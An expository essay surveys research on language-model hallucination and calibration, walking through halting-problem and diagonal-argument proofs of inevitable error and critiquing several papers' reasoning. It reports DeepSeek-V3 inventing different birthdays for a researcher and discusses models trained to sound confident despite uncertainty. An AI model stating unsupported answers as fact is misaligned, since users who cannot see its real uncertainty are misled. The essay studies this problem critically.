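# Eliminating Hallucination and Achieving Calibrated Uncertainty in Language Models: What Computability Theory Rules Out and What It Leaves Possible

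## Two standards for a language model's answer

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it produces words that plausibly follow. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models with further training. Their replies are usually fluent whether or not they are true, and researchers call the false ones hallucinations. Whether hallucinations can be eliminated has become partly a mathematical question, because several proofs show that no program can answer every question correctly. Those proofs don't rule out the more modest goal of a model whose expressions of doubt are accurate.

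A question about a birthday shows the difference between the two standards. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's own birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

A model might answer that question with an unqualified "15 June", with "I don't know", or with the hedged answer "Possibly 15 June, but I'm not sure."

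These replies can be judged by whether they match the world or by whether they match the model's own uncertainty. By the first standard, the flat answer and the hedged guess both fall short because they give a wrong date for Kalai, while "I don't know" contains nothing false. By the second standard, the hedged guess does better than the flat answer. A model that produces a new date at every attempt has no settled answer, so a flat "15 June" overstates its confidence, while the hedged guess conveys its uncertainty fairly well.

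(There is also a cheaper way to be right. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn", which gives up precision instead of adding doubt. It only helps a model that has some information about the season.)

Matching the world can mean either never giving a false answer or giving the right answer to every question. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, sorts replies to questions with a single right answer into accurate responses, errors and abstentions, in which the model declines to answer. The post argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. A model can indeed avoid all errors by abstaining on every question, but nobody would use such a model. So a claim about whether hallucination is inevitable means little unless it specifies how many questions the model has to answer,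 which researchers call its coverage.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the prompt it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply ends. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the steps:

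P(reply | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

Suppose that after "His birthday is" a model gives "15" a probability of 0.05, and after "15" it gives "June" a probability of 0.2. The reply "15 June" then has a probability of 0.01. The model assigns a probability to every possible reply in this way, and each time it is asked, it draws a reply according to those probabilities. Nearly all the probability may be on one answer for a famous date that the training text repeats many times, but spread over much of the calendar for an obscure one. In the extreme case of a blind guess, OpenAI points out, the chance of getting a birthday right is 1 in 365.

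Users can turn off most of this randomness by setting the temperature, which controls how freely the software draws, to zero. The software then always takes the most probable token, but the same prompt often still gives different replies. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this remaining variation mainly to server load. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The order affects the result because computers round as they add. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. Tiny differences like this can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the software picks. Because this variation comes from how the server does arithmetic, it reveals much less about a model than the spread of its answers under ordinary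 sampling.

That spread lets us define "the model's own uncertainty" without deciding whether a model has anything like feelings of doubt. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, measure it by asking a model the same question many times. Their confidence score for an answer is one minus the share of repeat answers that contradict it. Differences of wording don't count as contradictions, so "1961" and "August 4, 1961" agree about the year of Barack Obama's birth. On DeepSeek-V3's three dates, "15 June" would score one third, because two of the three contradict it, though three replies are far too few for a serious estimate.

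A high score shows that a model is consistent, but a consistent model can still be wrong. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it returned either 2 or 3 each time. The answer is 1, so the model would still have been wrong if it had answered 2 all ten times.

### What counts as a hallucination

Whether the hedged guess is a hallucination depends on the definition used. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Summarisation researchers then used it for any passage that the source document does not support, even a true one. Once models could answer questions without a source document, people increasingly used it to mean factual error. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026)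 keeps both senses, using "factuality hallucination" for text that conflicts with world knowledge and "faithfulness hallucination" for text that departs from the input.

The same sentence can be a hallucination in one sense but not in the other. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a prompt contains the statement that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, followed by a question about where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the prompt, while a researcher who studies factual question answering might not, because the reply is true.

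Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood, and mention a common alternative definition, output that has no grounding in the training data or the prompt. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the text supplied to the model, but papers differ on what "extrinsic" means. For Kalai and colleagues, an extrinsic hallucination contradicts the training data or external reality. In the older usage that Liu and colleagues describe, it is output that the source cannot confirm, and it may well be true.

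A third definition depends on tone. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark with human annotators, classes a hesitant wrong answer as an error but not a hallucination, because the model has not presented it as fact. Yona and colleagues likewise reserve the word for confident errors, meaning incorrect information without appropriate qualification. OpenAI's post uses two definitions within a few paragraphs. The first is that a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true", and the second is plausible but false statements, with no mention of confidence.

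To see how much turns on the choice, suppose that the prompt includes a short biography of Kalai which leaves out the birthday.

| Reply | Any false answer | Unsupported by the source | Confident error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "15 June" | Hallucination | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| "Possibly 15 June, but I'm not sure" | Hallucination | Hallucination | Not a hallucination |
| The correct date, recalled from training | Not a hallucination | Hallucination | Not a hallucination |
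| "I don't know" | Not a hallucination | Not a hallucination | Not a hallucination |

Under the confident-error definition, a developer can remove a hallucination by adding a hedge, without making the date any more accurate. Liu and colleagues object to treating the whole problem as one of confidence. They imagine a model that operates a web page but whose internal picture of the page is missing its "Submit" button. A well-calibrated model may report that it is unsure how to proceed, which avoids a false statement but leaves the form unsubmitted. They are right that doubt cannot replace missing knowledge. The objection is weaker when a person reads the answer, since someone who sees "I'm not sure" next to a date can look the date up.

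Their own definition is somewhat inconsistent about bluffing. Formally, a reply counts as a hallucination if at least one claim in it is false according to a stated reference, such as a document, a database or the real world, with a stated rule for which source takes priority when sources conflict. A bluffed birthday meets that definition. Yet in explaining the definition, they set aside errors of incentive, where a model may register its uncertainty but training has pushed it to sound sure anyway. Yona and colleagues treat those cases as nearly central to the problem.

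Each of these definitions is acceptable, but an argument that switches between them will be wrong. From here on, "hallucination" means a false statement that a model gives as an answer, whether or not the model hedges it, and "confident error" means a hallucination given without an appropriate expression of doubt.

### A question that no program can always answer

Requiring a model to be right about everything conflicts with a result from the 1930s. A function is computable if some program produces the correct output for every input after a finite number of steps. Many yes-or-no problems are computable. For example, a program can take any whole number greater than 1 and decide whether it is prime by trying to divide it by every smaller number except 1.

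The halting problem is to write a program that can decide, for any program and any input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program and waiting can show that it stops, but not that it runs forever, because a program still running after a week might stop the next day.

A short proof shows that no cleverer method works in every case. Suppose a program H solves the problem, so that when it is given the text of any program and an input, it always finishes with a correct verdict, either "halts" or "runs forever". We can then use H to build another program, D. When D receives the text of a program P, it uses H to check whether P would halt if given its own text as input. D then loops forever if the verdict is "halts" and stops at once if the verdict is "runs forever".

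When D runs on its own text, it stops if H answered "runs forever" and never stops if H answered "halts", so H is wrong either way. Everything in D apart from H is easy to write, so H cannot exist. Mathematicians call a class of yes-or-no questions undecidable when no program can answer all of them correctly.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives this as the popular proof and notes that Alan Turing's original problem was slightly different. Turing asked whether a machine would go on printing digits forever. The proof uses a diagonal argument, a method Georg Cantor had introduced earlier to show that no list can contain all the real numbers. In a grid with a row for every program and a column for every program's text, each cell records whether that program halts on that text. The diagonal cells record what each program does on its own text, and D does the opposite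 in each case. D's behaviour therefore differs from every row in at least one place, but D is a program and should have a row of its own.

The proof concerns all programs at once, so it leaves many particular programs whose behaviour anyone can work out, such as one that prints a single word and stops. The proof also requires H to give a verdict every time. If H could return "I don't know" when it receives D, there would be no contradiction, because its answer would not be false.

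A language model running on a computer is itself a program, and anyone can ask it whether a given program will ever stop. A model that always answered such questions correctly would be the impossible H. The theorems on the inevitability of hallucination build on this observation and its diagonal method.

### Calibration, and how it differs from the model's own uncertainty

A model that can't always be right might still attach a suitable probability to each answer. No single outcome can falsify "X is 70% likely to be true", although Liu and colleagues treat it as a falsifiable claim, unlike the vaguer "X is likely true". Claims correctly rated 70% likely should still turn out false three times in ten. Testing such probabilities therefore requires many predictions, and weather forecasters have long experience of doing this.

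A rain forecaster is well calibrated if it rains 30 per cent of the time when the forecast is 30 per cent, 70 per cent of the time when the forecast is 70 per cent, and so on. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared about 14 months of forecasts for 42 places in the United States with the rain that fell. Short-term forecasts between 40 and 90 per cent were well calibrated, but low ones were not. The Weather Channel gave a 20 per cent chance of same-day rain on 4,930 occasions, and it rained on only 5.5 per cent of them.

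The same definition carries over to language models. Confidence is the estimated chance, from 0 to 1, that an answer is right. A model has answer calibration if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that seven in ten answers given confidence 0.7 are correct. Calibration does not guarantee that the confidence is informative. Rain fell in about 21 per cent of the periods that Bickel and Kim studied, so a forecaster who always announced a 21 per cent chance of rain would have been well calibrated but would not have helped anyone tell wet days from dry ones. Similarly, Yona and colleagues describe a model that gives every answer confidence 0.6 and is right 60 per cent of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help separate right answers from wrong ones.

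Calibration still depends on facts outside the model, because someone has to check which answers were correct, whereas agreement with the model's own uncertainty can be checked from the model alone. Suppose a model's repeated answers to a set of hard questions agree with each other 60 per cent of the time, and the model reports a confidence of 0.6 on each. Its reports match its own uncertainty, but if only 30 per cent of those answers are correct, it is badly calibrated.

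This gap shows up in trained models. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models to predict, before answering a factual multiple-choice question, whether they would answer correctly. The predictions tracked accuracy on questions close to the training data, but in other domains they tracked how concentrated the models' answers were, whether or not those answers were correct. Training the models to predict correctness had partly taught them to report their consistency, and this was what generalised across datasets.

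Yona and colleagues think that kind of self-report is worth pursuing in its own right. Eliminating hallucinations requires a model's output to match the external world, which they say has theoretical limits and practical drawbacks. What they call faithful uncertainty requires only that the doubt expressed in each answer match the model's internal state. They argue that this is feasible in principle, because the confidence signal is computable from the model's own weights, though they accept that current models are far from achieving it. They also accept that a faithful answer can be wrong. If DeepSeek-V3 had produced 15 June at every attempt, an unhedged "15 June" would have been faithful to its internal state but still the wrong birthday. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes" and see no remedy for them other than improving the model's knowledge.

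## Why no program can be right about everything

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, proved a formal version of the claim that language models must hallucinate. They used the same diagonal method that proves no program can always correctly determine whether a program will halt. Their result is different, however, in that for each model, one can construct a set of correct answers that the model fails to learn, even though some other program could produce all of them.

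### The formal world

Truth in ordinary language is hard to define, so Xu and colleagues work in a simplified world. It contains every finite string of tokens, and a ground truth function f assigns each string exactly one correct output. For the string "Is a shark a fish or a mammal?", the correct output might be "Fish."

A model h is a total computable function, which means a program that accepts any string, always finishes and returns a string. The proofs ignore its architecture and everything else about how it works. (A model that draws tokens at random becomes such a function once someone fixes the random draws.)

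Training supplies the model with pairs (s, f(s)), one after another. The model after i pairs is its i-th state, written h[i], and h[0] is the untrained model. Developers can stop whenever they like, after any finite number of examples. Xu and colleagues then say that h hallucinates with respect to f if every one of its states gets something wrong:

for every i there is a string s such that h[i](s) ≠ f(s)

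Under this strict standard, a state fails if it answers even one of infinitely many questions incorrectly. A hedged wrong answer counts the same as a confident one.

### Building a truth that defeats a whole list of models

If a program can list a set of models one by one, then by Theorem 1 there is a computable function f on which every state of every model in the set hallucinates. The set can include every model that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Xu and colleagues place all existing language models in this group.

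The proof starts by putting all the states in a single list: model A untrained, model B untrained, model A after one example, model C untrained, model B after one example, model A after two, and so on. Every state of every model eventually gets a place. The questions go in a list too. Suppose for simplicity that all the answers are whole numbers, and that the first four states answer the first four questions like this:

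| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1: model A, untrained | **4** | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| State 2: model B, untrained | 5 | **2** | 1 | 5 |
| State 3: model A, after one example | 5 | 3 | **6** | 3 |
| State 4: model C, untrained | 5 | 3 | 1 | **8** |
| Correct answer f | 5 | 3 | 7 | 9 |

The bottom row comes from adding 1 to each number on the diagonal, so state 1 is wrong about question 1, state 2 about question 2, and so on. Training helps model A, which learns from its one example that the answer to question 1 is 5. But the trained model is a new state with its own place on the diagonal, so it is wrong about question 3.

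The order of the list keeps this from being circular, even though f depends on the trained models and their training depends on f. State k has always seen fewer than k examples, so the construction has fixed all the answers in its training before it reaches question k. This also means that each state fails on a question that was not in its training.

The function f is computable. To answer question k, a program can generate the list as far as state k, carry out the training, put question k to that state and add 1. So some program gets every answer right, but it isn't on the list. Therefore no program can list all total computable functions, since f would then be on the list and would have to differ from itself. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) overlook this when they assume in their version of the proof that a program can list all computable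 models.

In the table, the untrained model A is right about everything except question 1, and one error would hardly matter. Theorem 2 deals with this by making the answer to question k differ from the answers of all the first k states. One way is to add 1 to the largest of them, which changes the bottom row to 5, 4, 8, 10. State 1 is now wrong about every question, state 2 is wrong from question 2 onwards, and state k is wrong from question k onwards. Each state therefore makes infinitely many errors. (Mohsin and colleagues try to prove the same thing by contradicting model number k mod (k + 1) at question k. The remainder is always k, so their construction contradicts each model only once.)

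Theorem 3 applies the same construction to a list containing a single model. So every computable model, however slow or powerful, has some computable f on which each of its states makes infinitely many errors.

It follows from Theorem 3 that no computable model can prevent itself from hallucinating (Corollary 1). A developer might have a model draft an answer, criticise the draft and rewrite it, or might have several models vote. Each arrangement is still one program that takes a question and returns an answer, so the theorem applies to it. Checking can still help, because the f on which a model and its checker fail together may differ from the f on which the model fails alone, and a checker might correct every error the model makes about a particular f.

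### The order of the quantifiers

By Theorem 3, for every computable model there is a computable truth function that defeats it, but no single computable truth function defeats every model. If f is computable, then some program computes it, and that program counts as a model under the definition above, so at least one model makes no errors about f. Similarly, for every whole number there is a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others.

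The construction looks up the model's answer and then chooses a truth that contradicts it. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a model has to learn an ordering, such as a ranking of songs, from pairs that show which item comes before the other. At each stage, the proof has the model compare two items that appear in none of the pairs so far, then defines their order as the reverse of its reply. Nobody could reliably do better from the same pairs, because they contain no information about how the two new items compare.

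An appendix to the paper contains a theorem in the opposite direction. If a program can list a set of total computable functions, then a single model can learn any function in the set from a finite number of examples. The model can go down the list and use the first function that agrees with all the examples so far. Every wrong function listed before the right one disagrees with it about some question, and the model discards that function when the question appears in training. A single model could therefore learn any truth function that is computable in polynomial time, though the model itself would need more than polynomial time.

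Xu and colleagues conclude that hallucination cannot be eliminated in the real world, because their formal world is part of it. Theorem 3 does not establish this. It rules out a model that could learn any computable truth, but the real world has only one set of facts, and some model might still get them right. Their practical advice is more careful, since it concerns models that learn only from input-output pairs and then serve as general problem solvers. Proving that every model must be wrong about the actual world requires a fixed truth that no program can compute.

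### One truth that defeats every model

Whether a program halts does not depend on which model someone asks. By the halting proof, every computable model that must answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether any given program halts gets at least one answer wrong. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, makes the same point about any set of numbers whose membership no program can decide. Imamura treats it as a standard consequence of results from the 1930s and distinguishes it from the theorem of Xu and colleagues.

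The number of errors must be infinite, as Mohsin and colleagues show with a short proof. Suppose that a model gave wrong verdicts on only 50 programs. A new program could store the right verdicts for those 50 in a table, check the table first, and run the model on everything else. It would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument works for any finite number of errors. It requires only that a correct table exists, not that anyone knows what belongs in it.

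The theorems of Xu and colleagues don't cover this case, because they apply only to computable truth functions. But their list of tasks on which models are bound to err includes one fixed problem that no program can solve: deciding whether one statement in first-order logic, a standard formal language for mathematics, follows from another.

### Undecidability at every stage?

Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024), in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, try to derive much more from undecidability. They argue that no improvement can remove the chance of hallucination at any of five stages in a model's work: assembling the training data, retrieving a fact, working out what the user means, generating text and checking it. Their general conclusion that no model can be right about everything is correct, because it follows from the short argument about halting, but most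 of the steps in their arguments about the separate stages do not hold.

In their argument about training data, they imagine a model that outputs the sentence "there exist true facts beyond the facts in my training database". If the sentence is false, the model has stated a falsehood. If it is true, the data can't verify it, so they still count it as a hallucination. Their proof therefore needs a definition of hallucination that includes some true statements. They are right that no finite dataset contains every fact, since there are infinitely many facts about addition alone. But a model can be right about facts that aren't in its data. A pocket calculator, for example, can add numbers without a stored list of sums.

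Banerjee and colleagues' proof about retrieval has a gap. They represent retrieval as deciding whether a program accepts one particular string *and no others*, where accepting a string means finishing and returning "yes". They claim that a method for deciding this would also solve the acceptance problem, the undecidable problem of whether a given program accepts a given string. It would not, because it would return "no" for a program that accepts the string along with others.

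One can repair the proof by first modifying the program so that it rejects every other string, as the paper does later for a different problem. Even then, the result is about predicting what arbitrary programs will do. It does not show that any particular system will fail to find a particular fact. For example, a program that searches a finite database for an exact match always finishes with the right result. The paper's argument about what users mean relies on the same formula and has the same weakness. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of hallucination research, repeats a version of that argument as proof that intent cannot be classified perfectly.

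They argue that no general method can predict whether a language model will stop generating text, because a transformer, the standard design for these models, can simulate any program. That requires unlimited room for text, but developers often cap the length of a reply. They then infer that a model can generate anything, including falsehoods, because it cannot determine in advance what it will generate. This doesn't follow, even without a cap. For example, a program could run another program in the background and print the letter A at every step until the other program stops. No general method can predict how many As it will print, but it will never print a B.

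The argument about fact-checking assumes that there is an ideal model, a program that gives the perfect response to every prompt, and that the checker has access to it. The argument is meant to prove that no finite series of corrections can always turn an ordinary model's answer into the ideal one. But the checker could discard the ordinary model's answer and copy the ideal model's.

In a test the paper also includes, chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all failed on the same prompt. The expected response was a five-word sentence preceded by a countdown that must keep growing, so it would have no first word. No finite reply could satisfy this, so the failures are little evidence about questions that do have an answer.

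*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) reads Banerjee and colleagues more charitably, as arguing that exhaustive fact-checking in real time is impossible in practice. That claim is plausible, but it rests on the work that checking requires and on missing information, and doesn't need the halting problem.

### A hierarchy with three levels

Xu's proofs treat a model as giving one fixed output for each input. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, a 2026 AAAI conference paper by Wang, Shi and colleagues, instead uses the probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs. It arranges the causes of hallucination in three levels, called the diagonalization, uncomputability and information-theoretic boundaries.

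The diagonal argument changes slightly here because a question may now have many acceptable answers. For each model on a list, the proof defines the model's most probable answer to one question as wrong and all other answers as acceptable. The model then errs at least as often as it gives that answer. If there are N possible answers, the most probable one must have a probability of at least 1/N, which Wang and colleagues use as their lower bound on the error. This bound is weak, because with a thousand possible answers, a model that spread its probability evenly would be wrong only one time in a thousand. If any string can be an answer, N is infinite and the bound falls to zero, although each model still has some chance of error.

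At the uncomputability level, the model must judge whether programs halt, and the measure of hallucination is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct verdict. Wang and colleagues show that for any tolerance below ln 2 (about 0.69), every model exceeds the tolerance on infinitely many programs. A score below ln 2 means that p is above one half, so a model that exceeded the tolerance on only finitely many programs would favor the correct verdict on all the others. Adding a table of correct verdicts for the exceptions would then solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

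This proof works, but its measure doesn't distinguish uncertainty from hallucination. A model that gave each verdict a probability of one half would score ln 2 every time, so it would count as hallucinating about every program, even though those probabilities might correctly reflect its uncertainty.

The argument at the information-theoretic level rests on the model's limited capacity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and a random string has no description much shorter than itself. Wang and colleagues take a truth function and change one of its answers to a random string too long for the model to hold. The model can then give that string only a tiny probability. The same conclusion follows without considering capacity. The probabilities of a model's replies to a prompt cannot add up to more than 1, so among a million candidate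 replies, at least one has a probability of no more than one in a million, and we can define that reply as the correct answer.

The example for this level is a request to recite a paragraph from page 78 of the novel *1984*. It doesn't fit the theorem, because the passage is fixed and finite, and a large enough model could store it. Of the three levels, only uncomputability uses a truth that stays the same for every model, while the other two use a truth chosen based on the models in question, as Theorem 3 does.

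### Time limits and a test with short strings

A model may also fail at a task that some program can do, because the task takes too many steps. If a model runs in polynomial time, then any task that needs at least 2ⁿ steps will defeat it once n is large enough, since 2ⁿ eventually outgrows every fixed power of n. Xu and colleagues give the example of listing all strings of n letters that use only a and b. There are 2ⁿ such strings, so merely writing them down takes that long. (Some of their other examples, such as deciding whether any of a set of whole numbers add up to a given total, are certain to defeat these models only if the unproved conjecture P ≠ NP is true.)

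They tested five models on the listing task between December 2023 and May 2024. The prompt told each model to answer directly rather than with a script. A model passed if at least one of three attempts contained all the right strings, with repeats allowed, and no wrong ones. The table gives the greatest string length at which each model passed. The tests went up to length seven for a two-letter alphabet and length five for a three-letter one.

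| Model | Strings of a and b | Strings of a, b and c |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-4 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 | 5 |

None of these models could list all 128 strings of seven letters, even though the full answer is only 896 characters long and the smallest context window was 4,096 tokens. Xu and colleagues call the results consistent with their theory, but they were surprised that the models failed on such short answers.

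The theory does not explain a failure at this size. Its time bound is asymptotic, meaning it applies only once n is large enough, and it does not specify how large. Writing out the list takes n × 2ⁿ characters, or 896 when n is 7. A program limited to n⁴ steps would have 2,401, which is more than enough at one step per character. The list is always too long for that limit once n reaches 10, and for a limit of 1,000n⁴ steps once n reaches 24.

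The results for three letters also suggest that time was not the obstacle. GPT-4 Turbo listed all 243 five-letter strings of a, b and c, which takes 1,215 characters, but could not complete the list of 128 strings, which takes only 896. It also failed the three-letter task when the letters were x, y and z, although changing the letters adds no computation. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not explain errors on problems a model is able to compute, and listing 128 short strings is such a problem.

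## How far the computability theorems reach

The computability theorems show that a model must make errors, in some cases infinitely many, but they do not give an error rate. Mohsin and colleagues write that infinitely many errors make hallucination "pervasive rather than exceptional", but an infinite number of errors doesn't imply a high error rate. A model that was wrong about every question longer than a trillion characters and right about all the others would make infinitely many errors, but nobody would ever see one.

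### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, turn this observation into a theorem. They begin by strengthening the negative result. Every computable model is a finite program, so a complete list of them exists as a mathematical object, even though no program can produce it. Applying the diagonal construction to that list gives a single truth about which every computable model makes infinitely many errors. (This truth cannot be computable, or some model would get it right.)

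Suzuki and colleagues also study how likely a user is to meet one of these errors. They assume that users' questions are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and define a model's hallucination probability as the chance that it gets the next question wrong. They prove that, with enough correct examples, a certain training method can bring this probability as close to zero as desired for any truth and any distribution, including the truth on which every model makes errors.

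The two results are compatible because an infinite set can have a tiny probability. Number the questions 0, 1, 2 and so on, and suppose that question i comes up with probability (1/2)ⁱ⁺¹, so that question 0 accounts for half of all requests, question 1 for a quarter, and so on. A model that is wrong about question m and every later question has a hallucination probability of

(1/2)ᵐ⁺¹ + (1/2)ᵐ⁺² + … = (1/2)ᵐ

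When m is 20, the model is wrong about infinitely many questions but makes an error less than once in a million requests. (Suzuki and colleagues give question i a probability of (1/2)ⁱ, but those probabilities would add up to 2.)

The training method in their proof, called the Rote Memorizer, is deliberately crude. It stores each training question with its answer. If a user's question exactly matches a stored one, it returns the stored answer. Otherwise it returns an empty string, which the proof counts as an error.

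The Rote Memorizer can fail on very long questions, but for any distribution we can choose a length n that only a small share of questions exceed. It can also fail on shorter questions that never came up in training. There are only finitely many questions of up to n characters, though, so after enough examples, the ones still missing make up only a small share of the questions asked.

"Enough" is a very large number. If the alphabet has k characters and a share δ of questions are longer than n, the proof asks for about

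(kⁿ⁺¹ / δ) × ln(kⁿ⁺¹ / 2δ)

examples to bring the hallucination probability below 2δ, and even then there is a small chance of an unlucky training set. Take an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, and suppose that 99 per cent of questions have at most 20 characters, which is just enough for "What is language?" To get the hallucination probability below 2 per cent, the formula requires about 8 × 10³³ examples.

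No method can avoid a requirement of this kind in the worst case. If the answers to different questions are unrelated, learning half of them reveals nothing about the rest, so a model that has seen half of a large set of equally likely questions will be wrong about half the time. Suzuki and colleagues derive this from a "no free lunch" theorem in learning theory. For strings of up to 20 characters, half the set is about 2 × 10²⁸ questions. They think real models must exploit regularities in language, and they don't conclude that such models need this much data. In their view, any guarantee with a realistic amount of data will have to assume some of these regularities.

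The theorem also requires every answer in the training data to be acceptable. Suzuki and colleagues call this a strong assumption, but note that it is essentially enough for the most frequent answer to each question to be acceptable. For undecidable questions, the result depends mainly on this assumption, because the Rote Memorizer can output whether a program halts only if someone has already supplied the correct answer.

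They conclude that when hallucination is a practical problem, it comes from the data or the algorithm, not from the diagonal argument. They are right about the diagonal argument, which puts no lower limit on the error rate. But their theorem doesn't show that anyone could collect enough data to achieve a low rate.

### When deployment does not resemble training

The Rote Memorizer depends on users asking the same kinds of questions as in training, with the same frequencies. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, accepts the result for a closed world, in which training data represents the conditions of use. (This is a different Xu from the lead author of the theorems.) But he argues that a deployed system faces an open world, where its tasks are not fixed in advance and the future may not follow the past. The paper's example is Bertrand Russell's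 turkey, which is fed at the same time every day and expects food again on the day of its slaughter.

Bowen Xu distinguishes hallucinations that contradict facts in the training data from those that come from generalising wrongly to new cases. Developers can in principle correct the contradictions, because the training data is finite. Xu considers false generalisation inevitable, because no finite experience can guarantee correctness in every new case. Training a second model to detect hallucinations would not solve the problem, since it would also encounter cases unlike those in its training.

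The argument identifies a gap in Suzuki and colleagues' guarantee, but it doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable, because a system can generalise correctly without any guarantee that it will. The paper traces the problem to David Hume, who argued that past experience can never make predictions infallible. His argument applies equally to people, and it can't be used to estimate how often a model will be wrong.

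The paper is more convincing on why a system shouldn't decline every unfamiliar question. If someone tells a system that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x, it should be able to work out 1 × 2. The Rote Memorizer would return an empty string. So the algorithm that makes hallucinations rare in the proof cannot generalise.

Bowen Xu also objects to the computability theorems themselves. Real systems accept inputs of limited length, so there are only finitely many possible inputs, and a large enough table could hold a correct answer to each. Such a table exists even for the halting problem if programs are limited to, say, a thousand characters, so undecidability does not rule out a system that is right about all of them. The difficulty is filling in the table, because a single program that could do so for every length limit would solve the halting problem.

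### What tools can add

According to Theorem 3 of Xu and colleagues, every computable model fails on some computable truth. They say the theorem is "inapplicable" to models that use external knowledge, because such models receive information about the truth beyond their training examples. They list search engines, calculators and code interpreters as tools that chatbots already use. Yet they also say that the theorem applies to a group of models working together, because the group is still one model. A model with a calculator is also one program, so it is not obvious why the theorem would not apply to it.

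Whether a tool can save a model from the errors in Theorem 3 depends on whether someone chooses the tool to suit the truth. If the truth is multiplication, a model that passes every problem to a calculator will get it right. Every truth in Theorem 3 is computable, so some program could serve as the ideal tool for it. But once the tool is fixed, the theorem applies to the model and tool together and gives another computable truth on which the pair fails. Someone who knew this new truth could build a tool for it too, but the theorem would then give yet another.

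No computable tool can enable a model to answer every instance of an undecidable problem. A program that calls another program is still a program, so if a model and a tool could always determine whether a program halts, together they would be H, which cannot exist. Running a program in a code interpreter can confirm that it halts but not that it runs forever, and a database can store only finitely many verdicts. Imamura notes that such proofs apply whether the system is neural, rule-based or a hybrid, because they use only its replies.

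In *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, Shi, Wang and colleagues claim that retrieval offers an "absolute escape" from these limits. In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt. Shi and colleagues represent this setup as a model with an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers every question of some kind, even undecidable ones. They prove that, for some choice of correct answers, every ordinary model hallucinates but a model with the oracle never does. However, the proof defines the correct answers as whatever the oracle replies, and the model copies the reply. Real retrieval uses an ordinary program to search a finite collection of documents, some of which may be wrong.

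Even a real halting oracle would leave some questions unanswerable. Programs that can consult the oracle have their own halting problem, and the usual diagonal argument shows that no such program can solve it. Theorem 3 covers every state a model passes through as it learns from more examples, so it also applies to continual learning, which Shi and colleagues propose as another escape.

Retrieval remains useful for ordinary facts. A model that can look up Kalai's birthday can state it correctly, and computability theory never ruled that out.

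### Abstention and coverage

A model that is allowed to say "I don't know" never has to make a false statement. Xu and colleagues reply that if a model answers any question outside its training data, some possible truth makes the answer wrong. They are correct, but their argument again relies on choosing the truth to contradict the model. Imamura instead fixes the truth in advance and asks how many questions a system can answer without ever being wrong.

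In Imamura's model, a system receives yes-or-no questions, always finishes, and replies "yes", "no" or "abstain". The system is sound if every "yes" or "no" it gives is correct. It covers a set of questions if it answers "yes" or "no" to all of them. For example, a system for the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops, might run the program for a million steps, answer "yes" if it has stopped, and otherwise abstain. That system is sound and covers every program that stops within a million steps.

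Ideally, a system would answer every question that a long enough search could settle, and abstain only on the rest. Imamura's theorem shows that this is sometimes impossible. Suppose the right answer is "yes" for every question in a set A and "no" for every question in a set B, and a program can list the members of each set one by one. Running both lists side by side until a question turns up gives the answer to any question in either set. If a question belongs to neither set, this search never ends.

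Now suppose that a system answers "yes" to every question in A and "no" to every question in B. The set of all questions to which it answers "yes" then contains all of A and nothing from B, so it is called a separator of A and B. This separator is computable, because the system always finishes and a program can check whether a question belongs to the set by putting it to the system. Some pairs of sets, called computably inseparable, have no computable separator. For such a pair, no computable system that always finishes can answer every question in both sets correctly.

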